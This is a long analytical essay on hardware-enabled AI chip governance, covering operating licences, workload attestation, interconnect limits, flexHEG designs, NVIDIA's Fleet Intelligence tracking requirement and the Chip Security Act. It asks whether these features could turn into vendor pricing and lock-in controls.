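Each block has an allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random number, and the owner passes it to whoever authorises use of the chip. The authoriser signs a licence for that number with a private key, and the block checks the signature against a public key built into the circuit. A valid licence raises the allowance, and each operation lowers it by one. At zero, the block stops doing a small but essential job, such as addition or routing data, and the chip can no longer compute correctly. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would equal 0.5% of the 80 billion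 transistors in an H100.

Petrie leaves open how anyone would decide which chips to authorise, but suggests that domestic regulators or the members of an international agreement could do it. A security block checks only the signature, so it can't enforce a rule about what the customer computes. Any commercial condition would have to come from the authoriser, which could refuse to sign until the customer had paid. It would have many opportunities to do this, since one of Petrie's calculations assumes two licences per block per day, and every restart resets the allowance to zero.

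If the public key is built into the circuit, a software update can't replace it. This can protect the customer when a regulator holds the matching private key, because the vendor can't later substitute its own, but it can also keep the customer under the vendor's control when the vendor holds the private key. Petrie recommends secure backups of the private keys, because chips would stop permanently if an attacker destroyed every copy. Customers' chips could also stop permanently if the vendor went out of business and nobody took over its keys.

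### Attestation of workloads

The EU places extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations but, according to Ansari, relies on the developers' own figures. Workload attestation would let a developer prove its figure without showing the regulator the model or its training data.

The chip measures its own activity and signs the result for the regulator to check, much as NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs already sign reports on their own state. This is harder when a model is trained on thousands of chips, because each chip does part of the work and passes results to the others.

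*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a way to add up the operations performed by many chips without counting any twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept a single total and added each total it received, chip A would record 5,000 operations, counting its own 2,000 twice. Under the paper's method, every chip keeps a separate count for each chip whose work has reached it. Chip A records 2,000 operations for itself and 1,000 for chip B, for a correct total of 3,000. A log covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, and the finished model could carry a signed certificate based on it.

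A vendor could use that certificate to charge by workload. For example, it could sell chips at a low price for training small models and charge a royalty on any model trained with more than a certain number of operations. Intel On Demand already used attestation to support billing by use.

Attestation could also help enforce restrictions on use. Software can often recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari cites classifiers that identified it with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody had systematically tested them against users trying to disguise their work. A vendor would face some of the same evasion that defeated NVIDIA's mining limit.

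Petrie and Aarne point out that software-based attestation makes records hard to fake but doesn't stop a developer from running other software. They suggest combining it with operating licences, so that the owner receives a new licence only after auditors have seen evidence that the chip followed the rules. A vendor could use the same combination to require a monthly report that its gaming cards had not trained AI models, and withhold the next licence if the report didn't arrive. Customers would then have to prove that they had kept to the terms, whereas NVIDIA now has to find those who break its data-centre clause.

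### Limits on connecting chips

Training the most advanced AI models takes thousands of chips that exchange data very quickly. A government might therefore let people buy individual chips but prevent them from building a large cluster without permission.

In the fixed set design, chips authorised in advance as a group communicate with one another at full speed but only slowly with anything outside the group. Ansari describes a proposal that would limit outside traffic to less than 1 gigabyte a second. Petrie and Aarne put the H100's fast links at 900 gigabytes a second, so the outside connection would be at least 900 times slower.

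O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap on how many other chips each chip can connect to. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identities of other chips before exchanging data with them. Only a trusted party, such as a regulator, can change the cap, and if that party lowers it, the chips automatically limit or shut down their connections. One way to enforce either design is to encrypt all traffic leaving a chip and give the decryption keys only to permitted chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's fast links would take about 3% of its computing power.

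An interconnect limit would suit market segmentation well. It would barely affect a buyer with a few chips, but it would make the same chips much less useful to a company that wants a large cluster. McAfee's analysis of damaged goods supports this kind of limit. NVIDIA's driver already blocks direct transfers between RTX 4090 cards, but Tiny Corp got around that by editing the driver. A limit in hardware or signed firmware would be harder to remove.

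The fixed set of chips could also give a vendor control over repairs. Chips in large clusters fail fairly often, and a group restricted to its original members could not use a replacement until somebody authorised it. O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement as an open research question. If only the manufacturer could authorise the new chip, the arrangement would closely resemble parts pairing.

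Interconnect limits may not last as a safety measure. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across continents at ordinary internet speeds. O'Gara and colleagues add that a few compromised chips could connect supposedly separate clusters. These weaknesses would matter less to a vendor, because a large buyer will still pay extra to avoid slow connections if training across them takes longer or needs more engineers. An interconnect limit could therefore support a price difference even if it failed to stop a determined AI developer.

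### flexHEG and rules that can change

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a programmable unit beside the AI chip that could do the separate jobs of operating licences, attestation and interconnect limits. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose it mainly for agreements between states that don't trust one another. They want its rules to be updatable because nobody can predict which ones governments will need as AI develops.

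The unit's main component is the guarantee processor, a small computer between the AI chip and the outside world that can inspect, encrypt or block data and instructions passing through it. A secure enclosure surrounds both chips. If its sensors detect tampering, the system erases the secret keys and can also permanently disable the AI chip, for example by blowing large numbers of tiny fuses. Petrie and Aarne consider the network interface controller, which links a chip to others across a data centre, the most promising component for third parties to turn into a guarantee processor. The controller sits on the main path for data moving between servers, but changing it would probably require more cooperation from chip designers or data-centre operators than changing a less central component.

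To change the rules, someone writes new firmware, and a group of authorised parties review and sign it. The guarantee processor accepts the update once enough different signers on its list have signed, such as five out of seven. Owners might prefer to keep the old rules, so Petrie and Aarne suggest periodic licences that each specify a minimum firmware version. If licences last three months, an owner can put off a new rule for three months at most. The licences can arrive by any route, so this works even for chips with no internet connection.

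Petrie and colleagues say the power to set the rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states. The hardware would work the same way if the vendor had that power.

A conventional lock enforces the limit its designers chose, whereas the guarantee processor can enforce any rule that a program can check with the information available to it, including rules nobody had thought of when the customer bought the chip. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) lists examples including limits on the size of training runs and datasets, checks on which training methods a developer uses, and compulsory licences for computations above a certain size. A vendor could turn each of these into a paid feature.

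Another proposed design could create strong lock-in. The processor could refuse to release a trained model unless it was encrypted so that only chips with the same mechanism could run it. The stated purpose would be to stop thieves from copying a dangerous model or removing its safeguards. But if only one vendor's chips could decrypt the model, customers couldn't move their own trained models to a rival's hardware. NVIDIA's CUDA clause, by contrast, makes software harder to move.

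The 2024 report acknowledges the worry that owners could be "forced to install arbitrarily restrictive rule sets". It mostly discusses overreach by governments, but a buyer has similar reasons to worry about a vendor. The vendor could impose new terms after the customer had paid for the machines and built a business around them, as Kodak did when it changed its parts policy.

Commercial rules may also be easier to program than safety rules. Petrie and colleagues admit that a flexHEG can't detect whether someone searching a program for vulnerabilities intends to repair or exploit them. A price usually depends on something much easier to measure, such as the number of chips in a cluster, the amount of computation or whether the customer has a valid licence.

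### Commercial versions could come first

Ansari rates the technical readiness of twenty mechanisms on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have production systems or working prototypes. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. Those rated "requires R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear way to be built yet. The table gives the ratings for the designs above and for any easier version that Ansari rates separately.

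| Design | Rating | Easier version |
|---|---|---|
| Operating licence enforced by the chip | requires R&D | near-term, if built on existing commercial security hardware |
| Embedded off-switch | requires R&D | none rated |
| Attestation of workloads on AI chips | requires R&D | recognising AI training is currently deployable with cooperative customers |
| Interconnect limit in the chip | speculative | near-term, if external equipment limits the cluster |
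| flexHEG attestation | requires R&D | none rated |

The rating for operating licences depends on who would try to get around them. A vendor mostly deals with companies that want support, updates and more chips, and would rather not be caught tampering, whereas a government would be trying to stop smugglers. The vendor could therefore use a version that Ansari considers too weak for a treaty.

Vendors could build weaker versions of these controls without any government involvement, and NVIDIA's vGPU licensing already slows unlicensed machines. This weakens the case for blaming chip governance for commercial locks. Chip governance could, however, add locks that are harder to break, a register of owners and a legal duty to keep the mechanism running. A vendor acting alone would have to pay for the stronger locks and the register, and persuade customers to accept all three.

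The public versions that could be deployed fastest would also depend most on the vendor. CNAS suggests starting with a firmware update that adds an early operating licence to exported chips. Petrie and Aarne note that such updates need substantial help from chip designers, because the chips accept only signed firmware. They estimate that once a manufacturer starts work, new chips with built-in flexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in advanced AI development. Until then, a government that wanted any control over chips already in use would probably have to rely on the vendor's signing key.

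### From a safety limit to a price tier

Suppose a group of governments requires a flexHEG on every AI chip and limits the size of clusters that can operate without further checks. If each chip performs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an H100 in simple whole-number arithmetic, a limit of 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second allows clusters of up to 1,000 chips.

A company wants to connect 200 of them. Following the method in the 2024 report, it gives the guarantee processors a list of the chips. The processors confirm that they all have the same list, add up the chips' speeds and get 4 × 10¹⁷. This is below the limit, so they exchange encryption keys and the chips communicate at full speed. Had the total been too high, the chips would have stayed on slow connections. In symbols, the processors allow a cluster of *n* chips if

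*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ ≤ *L*,

where each *s* is the speed of one chip and *L* is the safety limit.

Now suppose the vendor wants to charge for cluster size. It creates a Basic tier for clusters of up to 64 chips, a Plus tier for up to 256 and a Full tier for up to 1,000. The rule becomes

*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ ≤ min(*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ),

where each *T* is the limit for the tier that the owner has bought for that chip. Taking the lowest limit in the cluster stops customers from buying one Full chip and connecting it to 199 Basic ones. The safety limit still holds, because no tier goes above 1,000 chips.

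If the company's 200 chips are all Basic, it now has to split them into at least four clusters, such as three of 64 and one of 8. If the upgrade to Plus costs $2,000 a chip, the company has to pay $400,000 to get its original cluster back, even though the chips and their risk to the public are the same as before.

| Part of the system | What has to change |
|---|---|
| AI chip, guarantee processor and enclosure | nothing |
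| Each chip's identity and keys | nothing |
| Agreeing on the list of chips and adding up their speeds | nothing |
| Encryption that keeps other chips out of the cluster | nothing |
| Signature checks and compulsory updates | nothing |
| The limit in the firmware | one figure for everyone becomes one for each tier |
| Each chip's periodic licence | it now includes the chip's tier |
| The licence issuer's records | they now show what each owner has paid for |
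| Approval of the rule | the signatories have to accept the new version |

O'Gara and colleagues' adjustable cap already allows different limits for different owners, depending on what they have permission to do. The issuer could introduce price tiers by setting each owner's limit according to payment. This would be a small technical change and might not require new firmware.

The 2024 report suggests letting owners return permanently to a minimal rule, such as a fixed limit on cluster size. That would limit which uses the vendor could charge for. With a permanent limit of 256 chips, the company could revert and run its 200-chip cluster without paying, but with a limit of 64 it would still need the Plus tier.

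The main obstacle to enforcing commercial terms is getting approval. If seven governments hold signing keys and five have to approve new firmware, the vendor would have to persuade five governments to let it charge their own companies more, which seems unlikely. But Petrie and Aarne suggest that a smaller majority could approve changes to settings within an agreed range. If that range covered any limit up to 1,000 chips, lowering the limit to 64 for some owners might need only the smaller majority.

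Petrie and Aarne's design also lets an update change who approves later updates. The governments might let the vendor set limits below 1,000 chips to save themselves work, and perhaps so that it could respond quickly to security problems. The vendor could then introduce price tiers without asking them again. If the vendor had been the only signatory from the start, as NVIDIA is for its GPU firmware today, it would never have needed the governments' approval.

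## What does the chip tracking now required of some customers give NVIDIA?

NVIDIA has begun to impose one kind of chip tracking without waiting for Congress to require it. On 30 November 2026, it announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for monitoring GPUs and verifying their identity and location. The stated purpose is to stop smugglers from taking chips to places where US export controls forbid them. But the tool also sends NVIDIA data on how heavily customers use their chips, which could help NVIDIA decide what to charge them.

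### Finding a chip by timing its reply

GPS signals are too weak to reach a chip inside a data centre, and they are easy to fake. The main alternative is to time a message. In the method that Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes, a trusted "landmark server" at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with its authenticated identity. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

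*d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2.

Here *d* is the distance to the chip, *t* is the time between sending the signal and receiving the reply, and *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. The formula divides by two because the signal travels to the chip and back.

If a chip that should be in Malaysia responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. That rules out the Chinese mainland. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the chip is probably within 1,000 kilometres. Response times to servers in other places narrow down its location further. Fewer than 500 servers could give good accuracy worldwide, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* The chips already have the hardware to communicate, so NVIDIA would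 need only a firmware update.

Cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays, so these limits are larger than the chip's true distance. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research group, puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal in fibre covers 20 miles and back in about a third of a millisecond, so even a small unexplained delay would make the estimate inaccurate. Some supporters of compulsory location checks give a more cautious figure of about 50 miles.

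With an error of 20 miles, the method can distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not one data centre from a neighbouring one. It can't always distinguish Malaysia from Singapore either, since they are only about a mile apart at the narrowest point. It also can't show who is using a chip.

An owner can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away. To make a chip in China appear to be in Malaysia, a smuggler would have to do something harder, such as extract the chip's secret key and have a computer in Malaysia reply in its place. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) recommends backing up the timing checks with physical inspections. It concludes that the checks would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that their shortcomings have received too little attention.

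NVIDIA appears to use a version of this method. In December 2025 TechInformed relayed a Reuters report that the company had privately shown customers software that could estimate a chip's country from GPU data and the time taken to communicate with NVIDIA's servers. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says Fleet Intelligence relies on the same two kinds of evidence. NVIDIA's November announcement gives no accuracy figure, and CSET's 20-mile figure applies to timing checks in general.

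NVIDIA's *Usage*, the tool's user documentation, describes a simpler location record, a "compute zone" that the customer can type in for each machine. This helps the customer organise its inventory, but a smuggler could enter a false zone.

### From optional tool to requirement

NVIDIA presented the software in December 2025 as an "opt-in, customer-installed service" for keeping GPUs running well. The software would warn customers about overheating, power spikes and failing parts, and it could not change how a GPU worked. NVIDIA made it generally available for free in May 2026.

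By early November, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official NVIDIA partners, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The announcement of 30 November extended the requirement to neoclouds anywhere outside the United States, whether or not they sought partner status. Fleet Intelligence had changed from an optional maintenance tool to a requirement for some customers in less than a year.

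Here a commercial product acquired a public purpose, which is arguably function creep, but in the opposite direction from the one that worries critics of chip governance. The purpose may not have been entirely new, since Reuters was already reporting on the location feature in December 2025.

NVIDIA was under political pressure when it made the change. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to a Senate committee three days later, and the US Commerce Department had just issued a rule on remote access to AI chips. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) reported the rule on 16 November. The rule was meant to close a loophole that let Chinese companies rent chips in another country and use them over the internet without importing them.

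A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026). Companies also need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where US officials see a higher risk of diversion (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026).

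Location checks do little to enforce the remote-access rule, because a neocloud can rent a chip to a Chinese company without moving it. Enforcement depends on knowing who the neocloud's customers are, so the rule gives the government, and NVIDIA on its behalf, a reason to ask neoclouds for more than the location of their chips.

### What happens to a neocloud that refuses?

NVIDIA presents the requirement as part of its own compliance programme and has not disclosed what it will do if a neocloud refuses. Its leverage seems to come mainly from its control over supply. Voltgrid News calls the tool a condition of buying, but it is unclear from the announcement whether NVIDIA will write that condition into sales contracts.

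A company that needs more GPUs may accept tracking to get them. Martin quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a server supplier with a hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin called the new measures "another hurdle" for honest customers, but said the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped it get approval for GPUs.

NVIDIA could refuse to sell a neocloud any more chips, but it can't use Fleet Intelligence to switch off the ones the neocloud already has. The software only monitors the chips, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* explains. A customer can disconnect a machine with one command, which deletes its credentials and stops it from sending data. NVIDIA could notice that the reports had stopped, but it couldn't tell from that whether the customer had smuggled the chips, sold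 them or retired the machine.

NVIDIA also controls who can join Fleet Intelligence. *Signing Up for Fleet Intelligence* tells customers to complete a survey and an application, which then goes through a review. A rejection would be a minor inconvenience if the tool were optional, but if the company makes enrolment a condition of supply, a rejected neocloud might be unable to buy NVIDIA's chips.

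NVIDIA has not announced when neoclouds must comply or which GPU models the requirement covers. It says the tool now reaches more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs but gives no total for comparison. That is evidently a small part of the total, since it has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own DGX Cloud service alone.

### What leaves the customer's machines

Fleet Intelligence uses an agent, a small program that runs on each of the customer's servers. According to NVIDIA (2026), the agent monitors each GPU, including its power, temperature, clock speed, memory, faults and utilisation (how busy it is). It also monitors the server's main processor, disk and network use, NVIDIA software, and containers (packages in which customers run their programs).

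The agent sends its readings to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs, and the customer sees them on a dashboard. The service keeps data for 365 days unless the customer changes the period, according to NVIDIA's *Settings*.

Fleet Intelligence also uses attestation to check the identity and configuration of Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, every day or on request. It does not support this on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, so a report from a Hopper machine is weaker evidence that a particular chip is still where it should be.

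The US government would receive data through audits by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls. NVIDIA says the tool lets customers verify their products for those audits. The company has not disclosed whether BIS will receive any data outside the audits.

When NVIDIA released the tool in May, it said the service would continuously gather anonymous fault data from all users, which it would use to help predict failures. This should benefit customers, and it also gives NVIDIA a lot of evidence about how its products fail. The agent's source code is public, so customers can check what data leaves their machines, but not what NVIDIA does with it afterwards.

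### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would legally require some form of location check. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. The revised text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" within a year of enactment for covered chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanism must, as far as practicable, make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

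The bill does not require electronic tracking. The department would choose among software, firmware, hardware and physical mechanisms, and regular audits at the customer's site would count. Rehman, who admits having no legal experience, objects that a customer could move smuggled chips before a scheduled audit and that the deadlines are too long.

NVIDIA's trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him in technical discussions that tracking was feasible. The representatives never put this in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relayed the interview from MIT Technology Review.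 NVIDIA's decision to require Fleet Intelligence supports Foster's account, at least for a basic form of tracking.

The bill also says it should not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The bill doesn't stop a vendor from adding such a mechanism, so a vendor could still sell chips with expiring operating licences.

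As introduced in 2025, the bill would also require the Commerce Secretary to study whether chips should have further security mechanisms, and to prioritize confidentiality when setting the requirements. The confidentiality duty would guide the department but would not by itself stop a vendor from using the data for its own business. The department could limit that use in its rules, and a customer with enough bargaining power could negotiate a limit.

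The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026. In mid-November, senators were considering it and two other chip-security bills for the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America. Congress was still weighing stricter chip controls for that bill on 3 December, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*.

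If the act passes, a vendor's access to the data will depend heavily on who runs the checks. CSET recommends making a single organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner. It suggests BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties for this role. If the designers had this duty, NVIDIA would have a legally required record of where its chips went after each resale. For the servers that time the replies, CSET recommends an independent operator certified by BIS, to avoid conflicts of interest. NVIDIA itself operates the servers for Fleet Intelligence.

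### What the data would be worth to a seller

Two neoclouds might each rent out GPUs for $2 an hour, one with customers for 90% of the available hours and the other for 50%. If an extra GPU were as busy as the existing ones, it would bring in $15,768 a year for the first company and $8,760 for the second. A vendor that could see both utilisation figures would know that the first company could afford to pay much more for its next GPU.

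In the earlier example of gamers and data centres, the vendor needed a lock because it couldn't tell buyers apart. Utilisation data would help NVIDIA tell them apart, and it could then charge them different prices for the same full-speed chip. Fleet Intelligence would also help NVIDIA detect resale, the other obstacle in that example. If a GPU with a known identity stopped reporting from one customer's account and appeared in another's, NVIDIA could infer that the GPU had changed owners.

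The table sets out how the same data could serve different purposes.

| Data | Use to the customer | Use in export control | Possible use to a seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU utilisation | finding idle chips | limited | judging what a customer would pay |
| GPU identity and location | keeping an inventory | finding diverted chips | spotting resale |
| Faults and temperature | repairing machines early | limited | improving products, forecasting replacements |
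| Server's main processor and network equipment | finding bottlenecks | limited | seeing where rivals' parts are in use |

NVIDIA would learn less about rivals' hardware than about its own. The agent is made for NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, so NVIDIA would not see a rack of AMD GPUs without the agent. However, the agent can list a server's main processor and network interfaces, both of which NVIDIA also sells. A drop in a customer's use of NVIDIA GPUs might also suggest that the customer was moving work to another supplier, though it could equally mean that business was slow.

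Utilisation data could be especially sensitive for neoclouds because NVIDIA may compete with some of them. NVIDIA's cloud agreement lists DGX Cloud among its services, and a company planning such a service would benefit from knowing how busy other providers are.

During a shortage, a vendor could also use the data to send chips to companies that had none to spare instead of to hoarders, which would help customers who would otherwise wait. NVIDIA already learns a lot about large customers from their orders and support requests, so Fleet Intelligence may add less to what it knows about them than to what it knows about small neoclouds that buy through resellers.

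### What NVIDIA's terms allow

It is unclear which of NVIDIA's agreements governs the data from Fleet Intelligence. Three current documents cover related products, and they differ in what NVIDIA may do with customers' data.

| Document | Purposes of collecting data |
|---|---|
| Software licence, May 2026 | setting up products, delivering services, checking licence compliance, detecting fraud, improving NVIDIA's products |
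| Cloud agreement, September 2025 | setting up systems, operating and improving the cloud service, diagnosing faults |
| Confidential computing terms, September 2026 | providing attestation, security, debugging and troubleshooting |

None of the three lists pricing or sales as a purpose. But NVIDIA's software licence is broad enough to cover a search for unlicensed use, and the phrase "improve NVIDIA products and services" could cover many kinds of market research. NVIDIA's cloud agreement seems to fit Fleet Intelligence best, because NVIDIA hosts the service. The agreement limits the use of usage data to running and improving the service, though it also lets NVIDIA investigate breaches of its terms and report activities to regulators.

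The confidential computing terms are the narrowest. They replace the broad list in the software licence, and NVIDIA promises to delete data such as IP addresses and GPU identities once it no longer needs them for the stated purposes. If these terms governed the attestation part of Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA would find it hard to justify using a GPU's identity to police resale.

A company that wants to offer attestation commercially, for example to people who rent its GPUs, needs a paid licence from NVIDIA. It must keep records of its use for at least three years, and NVIDIA can normally audit those records once a year and collect any underpayment with interest. Fleet Intelligence, by contrast, uses the same attestation service at no charge. The paid licence shows that NVIDIA treats attestation as a product, but the fee is for the software and is not evidence that NVIDIA exploits tracking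 data.

NVIDIA's announcements and user documentation for Fleet Intelligence describe using the data for maintenance, product improvement and export compliance, but not for setting prices, restricting resale or penalising customers who buy from rivals. Outsiders would struggle to detect such uses because companies negotiate large GPU orders privately. Convincing evidence would be a contract that tied a neocloud's price to its reported utilisation, or a case in which NVIDIA refused to support a lawfully resold GPU after Fleet Intelligence revealed its new owner.

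## Would chip governance features become commercial controls, and what would prevent it?

The prediction that chip governance features will become commercial controls depends on five conditions, and all of them have to hold:

1. The chip has a feature that can monitor or limit its owner.
2. The vendor holds the keys to that feature, or shares them.
3. Commercial use earns the vendor more than it costs.
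4. Customers can't take their business elsewhere.
5. No law forbids the commercial use.

A safeguard therefore has to remove only one condition. But the conditions affect one another. For example, if a government requires the feature on every AI chip, customers can no longer avoid it by choosing another vendor.

### The case for a slide

In *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* (2024), Jai Vipra argues that commercial control is a danger separate from government surveillance. The temporary licences that supporters of chip governance want would let the hardware provider or a third party decide what a customer may use a chip for. Vipra compares this with digital rights management (DRM), the locks that publishers put on films, music and e-books. DRM made it hard for customers to change providers and concentrated several markets. Vipra thinks chip controls might likewise end up mainly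 protecting intellectual property for commercial reasons, whatever their original purpose.

Vipra also gives an example of function creep. Police forces may introduce facial recognition to find missing children and soon use it for mass surveillance.

Neither DRM nor facial recognition is a close precedent for a governance feature becoming a commercial control. DRM was commercial from the start, so it shows how much harm a commercial lock can do, but not that a public lock becomes a commercial one. Facial recognition did change its purpose, but from one kind of policing to another. Vipra's essay also raises a different possibility, that a state might use the controls to favour certain companies over their competitors, which it could do even if the vendor held no keys.

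Koops defines function creep but does not estimate how often it happens. The definition helps separate two risks, because it covers only changes that are hard to perceive. A customer would certainly notice a new bill of $2,000 a chip, but might never notice that a vendor had begun to consult location and utilisation data before quoting a price. The AI Now Institute essay cites Bernal's view that the risk of function creep exists whenever somebody holds data, which fits the second case better.

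### A prediction from 2003

The security researcher Ross Anderson made a similar prediction long enough ago that we can now check it. In the early 2000s, Microsoft, Intel, IBM, HP and AMD were promoting "trusted computing", a plan to put a security chip in every PC. The chip would record which software the PC was running and could prove this to other computers, an early form of attestation.

In *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, Anderson (2003) warned that trusted computing would make it much more expensive to switch away from Microsoft. His example was a law firm that wanted to replace Microsoft Office with a free rival. In 2003 it would have had to install the new software, train its staff and convert its files. With trusted computing, it might need signed certificates from a thousand clients to move their protected documents.

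Anderson's *‘Trusted Computing’ and Competition Policy* explains the economics of this. In an industry that depends on lock-in, a company's customer base is worth about as much as it would cost all its customers to switch. If it were worth more, a rival could profitably pay them to switch, and if it were worth less, the company could raise its prices. Doubling switching costs should therefore double the value of the business.

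Most of what Anderson feared did not happen on PCs. Microsoft dropped most of its plan, and Windows Vista, released to the public in 2007, used the security chip mainly to encrypt disks. Ordinary Word files still open in rival programs. In 2008, most PC owners could ignore trusted computing, though Anderson had thought that turning it off might be intolerable by then. The chip eventually became standard, and Microsoft has officially required it for Windows since Windows 11 came out in 2021.

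Something closer to the prediction happened on phones. An Android app can check with Google that a phone is running certified software, and some banking apps won't run if it isn't. An owner who installs an independent operating system may be unable to use those apps, even if the system is secure.

Anderson was right about what attestation could do, but mostly wrong about when and where companies would use it. One likely reason is that PC owners could already run whatever software they liked and resisted losing that freedom, while phones had restrictions from early on. A data-centre GPU runs signed firmware, so in this respect it is more like a phone than a PC.

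### What a government mandate would add

The main argument against blaming chip governance for new commercial locks is that no government asked NVIDIA for its existing ones. A vendor that wanted to charge AI companies monthly could start developing an expiring licence now.

The first two conditions are only partly true today. Only NVIDIA holds the signing keys to its AI chips, and it can monitor some of them through Fleet Intelligence. But the chips have no built-in operating licence that expires, and the Chip Security Act would not require one.

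A law requiring an expiring licence on every advanced AI chip would get the licensing mechanism built, and would also protect the vendor from rivals selling chips without one. Rivals could still charge a lower licence fee. When Intel sold Xeons with locked accelerators, there was no such law, and customers could buy AMD processors instead.

The political debate may also favour commercially useful designs. In *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, Castro objects that operating licences would make American chips less competitive and leave foreign buyers worried about a remote shutdown. Castro finds the fixed set design much narrower and less controversial. However, vendors could also use its limit on connections between chips to segment the market.

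### When a commercial lock pays

A vendor that charges for a governance feature risks losing sales. Suppose it earns a profit of *m* on each chip, adds a fee of *f* per chip, and loses a share *q* of its sales as a result. The fee pays only if

*q* < *f* / (*f* + *m*).

Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026) puts the price of a high-end NVIDIA AI chip at about $30,000 and the company's profit margin at 75%, which implies a profit of roughly $22,500 per chip. The $2,000 fee from the earlier example of cluster tiers would raise that to $24,500, so the fee would reduce the vendor's total profit if it drove away more than about 8% of sales (2,000/24,500).

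The calculation changes for chips that customers already own. Suppose a company has 1,000 chips and plans to buy 100 more. A new fee of $2,000 on each installed chip would bring in $2 million. If the company paid the fee but cancelled its order in response, the vendor would lose $2.25 million in profit, more than the fee brought in. If the cancelled order were for only 50 chips, the vendor would gain $875,000 overall. Vendors therefore have the strongest incentive to use expiring licences against customers who have many chips and few new orders.

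A chip shortage makes both kinds of fee less risky for the vendor. If another buyer is waiting for every chip, the vendor loses almost nothing when a customer leaves. Huxiu reports that the largest cloud companies are expanding their data centres faster than chip supply is growing.

Commercial use could also damage the feature's public purpose. Once an operating licence collects fees, honest companies have a reason to pay for a bypass, which smugglers can then use too. NVIDIA's mining limiter had this problem because thousands of ordinary card owners wanted the bypass NiceHash was developing. Fewer countries might also accept the chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites Heim's warning that a remote off-switch could discourage even allied nations from using them widely.

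Commercial use of a governance feature could weaken export controls, which gives governments a good reason to forbid it. The vendor has a weaker reason to hold back, because it would collect the whole fee while the public would bear much of the harm. A government could correct this by threatening to withhold export licences from a vendor that misused the feature.

### Who could leave NVIDIA?

Estimates of NVIDIA's market power depend on what they count. Huxiu puts its share of the AI accelerator market at about 90%. The research group Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA's chips account for over 60% of AI computing capacity, and Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) puts the figure at about three-fifths. The estimates probably differ because the lower ones include chips that Google and Amazon designed and mostly use themselves.

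The largest buyers have real alternatives. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had the most of any company because of its own TPU chips. The five companies accounted for around half of NVIDIA's revenue from its flagship AI chips in 2023–2025, or about 10% each on average. By the earlier calculation, losing one customer of that size would make the $2,000 fee unprofitable.

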